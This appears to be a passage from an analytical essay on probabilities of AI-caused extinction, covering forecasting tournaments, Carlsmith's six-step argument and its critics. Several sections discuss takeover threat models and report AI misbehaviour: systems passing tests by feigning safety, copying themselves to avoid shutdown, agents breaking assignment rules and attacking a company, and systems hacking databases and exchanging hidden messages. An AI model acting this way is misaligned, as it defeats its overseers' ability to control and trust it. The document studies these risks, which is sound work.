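| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
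| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In 2022, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for a global catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10% would imply about a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100 after rapid progress. This estimate is rough because the two groups contained different people and the 2022 question did not assume a speed of progress.

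Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Much of the argument in the tournament was about the difference between killing a tenth of humanity and killing everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and argued that an AI would gain little from using resources to reach them. Others answered that an AI could kill these people without hunting them down, by using engineered diseases or by making the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

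The low figure from superforecasters also depended on when they expected advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When Hadshar's team asked 78 of them to assume it would arrive by then, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and they gave 3% for extinction by 2200. Under the same assumption, AI experts' figure for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and they gave 7% for 2200.

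Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), those on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2047. The panel's definition is easier to meet because it covers only non-physical work, and its superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in 2022. But if the 2022 group kept its 1% estimate for a world with AGI and adopted the newer dates, its overall estimate would be not far below 1%. The widely quoted 0.38% is therefore probably lower than what superforecasters would estimate today.

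### Why discussion barely narrowed the gap

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The experts' median had halved but was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubted that persuasion explained much of the change, because the news at the time could also have reassured the experts. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute says that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

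Some participants blamed the format. In comments on that announcement, one recalled that the team was made up of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, notes were written hastily, and feedback often took more than a week. By then, this participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with much closer contact between participants. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, held discussions online and met by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the experts in the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the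 median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A future in which machines rule over a large and prosperous human population would not count. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so even these small changes were not all due to the discussions.

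Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group started instead from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals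 died out.

The gap nearly closed when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a huge fall in population or a severe fall in human wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The wider definition must account for part of the change, so the sceptics do not merely expect the same disaster later. But 30% is surprisingly high for people who had put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in 800.

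Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. They considered it so unlikely that they did not expect it to change their view much. On average, one of the best cruxes would close only 1.2 points of a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

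Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the 2022 stalemate makes more sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views than if they weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people are especially prone to this when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

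That pattern is suspicious but does not prove bias. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would also make ordinary forecasts for two years ahead and alarming ones for fifty, because the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a straight line. Karger made a similar point in the interview.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post disagreed about which side should have changed its view. One wrote that an argument's failure to persuade a group of smart people with good predictive records is strong evidence against it, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument, since sceptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. The first reader's rule is better in general, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-term political and economic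 questions, where the past is a good guide, so their scepticism is weaker evidence about a technology with few precedents.

### Where the estimates fall

The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and the concerned group's 20% are substantial probabilities. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.12% are small but ordinary. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 30 million lives, and a 0.12% chance is nearly ten million. Even 0.12% is about ten times the one-in-8,000 risk at which removing the danger entirely was worth as much as saving a million lives for certain.

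The lowest median in the tournament was the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of extinction by 2030. For them, an argument for precautions that relied only on the risk before 2030 would be close to Pascalian. Their estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3,800 times higher.

Some individual forecasts were far below the medians, however. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Among the others, about one in 20 gave a chance of roughly one in a million or less, and the lowest answer was around one in 100 billion. Another one in 20 gave about 37% or more, and the highest answer was above 90%.

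Around 15 of the 163 participants believed that the risk of extinction was either zero or so small that only a Pascalian argument could justify much concern about it. They had studied the subject for months, with a financial incentive to think carefully, so a critic who puts the probability at one in a billion is not necessarily ignorant of the arguments.

Despite these differences, the groups mostly agreed about where to spend more effort. Hadshar reports that when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among different risks to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The only exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on such risks put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Both groups therefore ranked AI high among the dangers, but this doesn't show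 that they would support any particular law.

### Percentages and odds

All these estimates came from people who answered in percentages, and that format may have affected their answers more than anything they discussed. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

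The researchers then asked the same group for estimates in the form "1 in X", and showed them a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, compared with 5% for any cause in the earlier survey.

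The first AI estimate implies 160 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the second implies about 270. The same group therefore gave a substantial probability in one format and a Pascalian one in the other.

Asking for percentages may raise people's estimates, because most people see percentages in weather forecasts and opinion polls, where numbers below 1% are rare. Karger's example was an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She called herself an optimist about AI and human extinction, and when pressed for a probability, said perhaps 15%.

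The list may equally have pushed answers down. When the institute later removed the least likely events, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, whatever the list included. If so, one in 30 million is no more a real estimate than 2% is. The experiment also changed two things at once, by showing people the list and by asking for odds instead of percentages. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested testing these separately, for instance by showing people the rare events but asking for percentages.

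The institute's researchers write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero in everyday life, but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, asking about human extinction could itself make it seem more likely.

When Karger gave his interview in 2024, nobody had tried the odds format on the superforecasters or the experts. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader replied that even a much weaker effect could be enormous. If the format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, then the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about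 one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about one in 330,000.

Both would still be small but ordinary probabilities, with expected losses of around 30,000 and 24,000 lives. Losses of that size could justify some precautions, but a programme that removed the whole risk would no longer be worth as much as saving a million lives for certain. The way the question is asked could therefore determine whether a large programme is worth its cost, even if it didn't make the argument for the programme Pascalian.

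Researchers can study this problem without waiting for 2100 by asking people for the probability of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge and seeing which format produces answers closest to the true figures. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better. Until researchers use the best formats to ask experts and superforecasters about AI, the difference between 0.38% and one in 260,000 depends on an untested assumption about how well these people handle small numbers.

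A different confusion arises when a question asks people to predict other people's opinions and the answers are read as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the 2025 panel, originally reported the answers to one such question this way. The institute corrected the post after readers objected.

### Whose record should count

If superforecasters are usually right and experts usually wrong, a government should use the superforecasters' 0.38% and ignore the experts' 3%. The tournament was partly designed to test this, so it also included questions that would be answered within a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results for the first 38 of 172 questions.

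Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had done so by more. Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

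| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results give only limited reason to trust the experts about extinction. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. They also concern how capable AI would become, and a sceptic can accept that AI is better at mathematics than expected without thinking that it will kill people.

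They do weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low estimate, their belief that advanced AI was far away. Their estimate for extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, so an error about the speed of progress matters. Another test comes in 2030, when the tournament will settle whether Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

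Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no disaster will have a perfect record until the first disaster, so a good record on such questions is weak evidence that a forecast about extinction is accurate.

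The institute also checked whether participants with better short-range records gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a government could not choose between 0.38% and 3% by following the best short-range forecasters.

Participants with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, gave 0.24%. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so a high score may only show that they know their colleagues well.

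Self-selection may have skewed the experts' forecasts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% dropped out before the end, compared with 19%. One reader of the announcement suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, their 3% estimate may be a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. It is close to the 5% median in AI Impacts' much larger surveys, but the questions in those surveys covered disempowerment as well as extinction and mostly set no date.

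Neither group's track record justifies ignoring the other. An official could average 0.38% and 3%, which gives about 1.7%, or take the geometric mean, which is about 1.1%. Karger advised checking whether a decision would be the same under the low and high figures, and being much less confident if it wouldn't. A precaution that is worthwhile only at 3% requires a good argument for the higher figure, and the forecasters exchanged arguments for months without either side convincing the other.

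## Whether arguments and observations support the numbers

One way to test a figure such as 5% is to break it into parts. The estimator lists what would have to happen before AI caused a catastrophe, gives each event a probability, and multiplies. The result is no more reliable than the inputs, but unlike a bare number from a survey, it lets a critic see which inputs to dispute.

### Carlsmith's six steps

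In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He divided the estimate into steps, and the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

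| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
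| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, though he considers that a fairly specific behaviour and isn't sure how common it would be.

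He is also unsure that a costly disaster would lead to a permanent loss of control. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, could prompt recalls, new laws and treaties. The United States cut back on nuclear power partly because of accidents, and people have largely avoided human cloning. Such corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly, if cautious companies lost out to reckless ones, or if dangerous systems behaved well until nobody could stop them.

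Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the six steps. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI cannot explain the whole increase, because the six steps would multiply to only 7.9% even if the first were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step or the other routes. His figure includes futures in which people survive but lose power, so it is not a probability of extinction.

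Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, would give the later steps much lower probabilities. They point out that AI depends on people for its chips, electricity and repairs. Before it could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each development would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular objections.

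This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could come suddenly, but checkpoints only help if somebody uses them, and companies might deliberately pass every one because automating mines and factories would save them money. Richards and colleagues also compare the case for making AI extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager. They suspect that most AI researchers would refuse to stop their research or have it regulated like nuclear weapons, and infer that these researchers privately consider extinction a remote prospect. That inference looks weaker since the 2026 survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced systems.

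### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, work in the opposite direction. They ask how humanity might survive, and find four main routes:

- **Technical plateau.** Researchers never find out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
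- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see a serious difficulty with each. Progress in AI has been fast, and millions of systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country and company would gain by breaking it. AI systems might compete with people for resources or resist attempts to control them. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because the risk from even brief periods when new dangers outpaced safety methods would add up over time.

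If each of the four routes has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The chance of catastrophe falls to one in 10,000 if each route has a 90% chance of working, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. If the routes have chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order listed, it is 21.6%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get the total risk below 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, you then need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if such AI arrived anyway. It is useful to ask optimists how confident they are of this, but one could reasonably answer 95%, which would bring the total risk down to 1%.

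Cappelen and colleagues' 5% is also not comparable with Carlsmith's, because it covers the next few thousand years. They relied on this long period when they answered their critics, arguing that even nation-states might cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time. A 5% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years would be about one in 600 per century. They don't expect the risk to be spread so evenly, but anyone who quotes the 5% as a risk to people alive today needs a further argument about timing.

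### From 0.1% to 40%

Small disagreements about each step can produce a very large disagreement about the product. The sceptic and the worried researcher in this table are invented, but none of their answers is too implausible to discuss seriously.

| Step | Sceptic | Carlsmith | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| Strong incentives | 50% | 80% | 90% |
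| Safe versions much harder to build | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Permanent loss of power | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Existential catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.1%** | **5.1%** | **40%** |

The sceptic and the worried researcher differ by at most a factor of five on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of about 370. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got totals from 1% to 40%. He says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

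The survival method is just as sensitive to its inputs. Four routes to survival that each have an 82% chance of working leave a 0.1% risk of destruction, and four at 20% leave a 41% risk. Cappelen and colleagues write that their most optimistic character thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as their pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between the two characters' estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

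But a chain like Carlsmith's doesn't easily produce a Pascalian probability. To reach one in a million, a sceptic would have to put all six steps at 10% or judge one step nearly impossible. Doctorow, who thinks present techniques will not lead to intelligence, could do the second, but he would need to be almost certain that nobody will find other techniques by 2070.

Each method is also prone to its own mistakes. Carlsmith warns that when people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. The sceptic's 15% for a permanent loss of power is meant to describe a world in which AI systems are already seeking power and have done a trillion dollars of damage, but it might be sensible only for the world as it is now.

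The number of steps also affects the final estimate, because people are reluctant to call anything 99% likely. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step cannot get a combined probability above 53% from six steps, or above 12% from 20. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three steps and again got about 5%, though he was used to his own numbers by then. But when an argument has very few steps, readers can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

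A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Bengio allows for this in a formula with four probabilities:

*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D))

Here A is a condition that makes the danger possible, B and C are two ways it could then arise, and D is the chance that existing defences would protect us. If A is 50%, B and C are 20% each, and D is 80%, the risk is 3.6%, or 2% without C.

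A list of survival routes has the opposite weakness, since leaving out a route makes catastrophe look more likely than it is. The routes may also fail together. Four independent safeguards that each work half the time leave a 6.25% risk, but if a race between companies would defeat all four, and there is an even chance of such a race, the risk is 50%. The failure of one safeguard can also make another more likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. As a result, nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They don't recommend letting accidents happen, but the example shows that an estimate of how much oversight reduces the risk has to include its effect on the chance of a ban.

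Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, focuses more on uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose that each of four steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The average risk is 6.25%. In 11 of the 16 possible combinations the risk is below 1%, but in one it is 66%, and that case accounts for most of the average. Bates's own model gives a best estimate of 1.6%, and he stresses that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is true, a government doesn't know which world it is in, so it needs the average to calculate an expected loss. Bengio likewise recommends averaging the result over everything one is unsure of.

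### The objection that these numbers are guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use any of these estimates. They agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would make the problem a top priority for society, but they think nobody has good grounds for 10%, or for 1%. They argue that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, and that a government owes people the same kind of explanation when it restricts their freedom. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate.

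The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. The group is called a *reference class*, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI doesn't have one. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

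Estimates of the risk depend heavily on which past extinctions they start from. One commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post whose writer puts the risk at a few percent, started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. The commenter's own guess for humans over the next ten years was even lower, at one in ten million. The worried group in the 2023 forecasting project started instead from the mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both comparisons use real extinctions, but no record shows which one fits AI.

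A tested theory can also support a probability estimate. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to a loss of control. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this much less reliable than those behind asteroid estimates.

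Narayanan and Kapoor describe the remaining basis for an estimate, the forecaster's judgement, as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that people gave in the 2022 tournament and found no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. One forecaster might imagine an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster, and another an AI that leaves to look for resources in space. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these forecasts as speculation, no more credible than anyone else's.

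Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good record on other questions would support their estimates of AI risk. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so badly overestimates very rare events. If both answer questions about events of every likelihood, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such a bias.

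This goes too far, because the result depends on the mixture of questions. Suppose every question were about an unrelated event with a one-in-a-million chance. A forecaster who gave each event 1% would expect three to happen in 300 questions, and would put the chance of none happening at about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose the bias, but they would provide no evidence about whether an AI catastrophe is one of these very rare events.

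Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published figures to be too high. People who enter AI research tend to believe it will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. One common scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

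### Deciding without a reliable number

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader was happy to look for policies that help even if the risk is low, but wanted them to also help if it is high.

In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That principle is about how governments should treat their citizens, so it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. It is persuasive when people endanger only themselves, but much less so when a company's product might kill people who never agreed to its release.

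Ignorance favours neither a low number nor a high one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we can't be confident that we would survive technology that might arrive within a decade, and that even a 1% chance of developing it by then justifies urgent precautions. In a discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, which makes the same case, a commenter objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular one is very small. That would be right about a decade chosen at random, but this decade isn't typical, because companies are spending more than a trillion dollars on AI in it. The spending is some evidence about the chance for this decade, though it doesn't show that 1% is correct.

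Carlsmith adds that people bet on the future whether or not they make forecasts. A government that allows a company to release a powerful system is acting as if the danger were small enough to accept. It still makes that assumption if it refuses to write down a probability, but the assumption is harder to see. This is the strongest reason for making estimates, but it doesn't make a poor estimate better.

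Another reader pointed out that no p(doom) has an obvious "doing nothing" case to measure against. Astronomers can estimate the natural risk from asteroids and then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. But people make AI, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want products that do as they are told. Two people could agree about every fact and still answer 2% and 20%, because one expects governments to act and the other doesn't. Bengio avoids part of this problem by asking for the risk if regulation stays as it is.

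Some steps in the chain also have better scientific support than the chain as a whole. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides a risk into a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. If AI helps somebody design a deadly virus, the virus is what kills people, and disease specialists know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible. He adds that if it is possible, somebody might eventually make it without AI. He is criticizing people who talk only about AI, but his argument also gives a government a way to respond to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The government can ask the relevant scientists about each step, even if nobody can measure the total risk.

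### Two mathematicians weigh the case

AI's successes in mathematics led many mathematicians to think about the danger in 2026. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of Britain's national academy of sciences in September. Green argues that mathematicians can see, without relying on AI companies, that the speed of development is very worrying. Their experience is good evidence that very capable systems will arrive soon, but much weaker evidence about whether those systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

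The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers is more hesitant. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, but the figure is about 800,000 if he means a thousandth of a 10% risk. Either way, somebody still has to show that mathematics can reduce the risk at all.

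Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people first, the next holds the standard answers, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections all came from the bottom layer. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. One standard answer is that Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that makes and carries out plans towards an objective, which a chess program does without having desires in the human sense.

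Gowers also describes a bias that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. For a long time he avoided the subject, partly because he feared he would come to believe the risk was 30% and feel obliged to act. People who avoid the subject don't join AI safety groups or answer surveys about extinction, and their unexamined doubts are no better informed than the high estimates of people who enjoy talking about doom. Gowers does not try to persuade readers of any particular level of risk.

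In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who works on the mathematics of black holes, rejects the idea that AI will soon improve itself without human help, with each version building a better one at an accelerating pace. Some systems already rewrite parts of their own software and test the changes, but people choose the objectives and the tests. He compares the problem with creating life. Biologists can make many components of a cell, but after seventy years of trying they cannot assemble a living one from simple chemicals. He also asks what a machine would have to optimise to discover calculus or evolution. For the foreseeable future, he expects humans to make the major advances in AI that need new ideas.

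Klainerman's own examples weaken that expectation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that writes code, can improve its own ability to make later improvements. AlphaEvolve proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it depends on. Both already do part of the work of improving AI, and Klainerman gives no firm reason why that part should stop growing, though he is right that neither comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, though he would answer that solving a set problem is different from inventing a new concept.

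The comparison with living cells is weaker than it looks, because AI developers are starting from working systems rather than simple chemicals. AI could speed up research a great deal while people still supplied the chips, the money and some of the ideas.

Even if Klainerman is right, some danger remains. Carlsmith says he puts less emphasis on AI improving itself than other writers do, and Cappelen and colleagues think that large numbers of human-level systems would be dangerous enough. Slower progress would give governments more time to correct mistakes, which is a good reason to lower the estimated chance of a permanent loss of power, but not to one in a billion. Klainerman accepts that errors and failures of control matter, though he calls the fear of extinction exaggerated and doesn't give a probability.

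### What AI systems have already done

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's steps to narrower claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether AI systems know when they are in training, whether they develop goals that conflict with people's, and whether they seek power to achieve those goals. Observations from 2026 provide much more evidence about some of these claims than about others.

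In September 2026, journalists repeatedly covered an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the summary of news reports in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026), "swarms" of AI agents attacked the company after breaking the rules of an assignment to complete it. If that summary is accurate, the incident supports the step in which people use systems that look safe but are not, because whoever set the assignment presumably did not expect an attack. However, completing an assignment is a much narrower aim than taking control of a society.

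Carlsmith's next step requires over a trillion dollars of damage, and Oliver mentions nothing on that scale. People also noticed the attack and discussed it publicly. Carlsmith expects quite a few such warnings before any very damaging failure, and these warnings lower the risk if companies and governments respond to them.

The same year's events can make someone more worried about one step and less worried about another. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reports less confidence that intelligence makes AI systems morally good, after such systems hacked into databases and sent each other hidden messages. It calls this evidence fairly weak, and also reports more optimism that people would identify and stop a dangerous system. Both changes seem sensible, but giving the estimate to two decimal places seems too precise.

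As a rough calculation, suppose that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are twice as likely if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. Seeing such an incident should then raise Carlsmith's probability for that step from 40% to 57%, and his total from 5.1% to 7.3%. A sceptic who started at one in a million for the same step would move only to two in a million. Observations like these cannot by themselves turn a minute probability into a substantial one, and people who began far apart will remain far apart for some time.

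Claims about AI risk differ from Pascal's mugging because new observations can make them more or less likely. The mugger behaves the same way whether or not he has magic powers, so nothing Pascal sees in the alley bears on his story. If the mugger made a parked carriage vanish, Pascal would have reason to reconsider. Claims about AI can gain or lose this kind of support every year. If systems became far more capable and stopped breaking the rules of their assignments, Carlsmith's estimate ought to fall. He chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether he was right. This gives an answer to Doctorow's question about how you know when you have lost.

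## The comparison with a plane that has a 10% chance of crashing

Outside the field, many more people have heard the risk put as a question about flying than will ever work through Carlsmith's six steps. The question is whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run a non-profit that campaigns for safer technology, asked this in early 2023 in a talk to heads of institutions and news organisations. The podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists as its first takeaway that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. In The Singju Post's transcript, the speakers move straight from that statistic to the plane, and add that people are already boarding it. When Raskin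 repeated the comparison on television, the presenter Lester Holt replied that he would stay at the gate.

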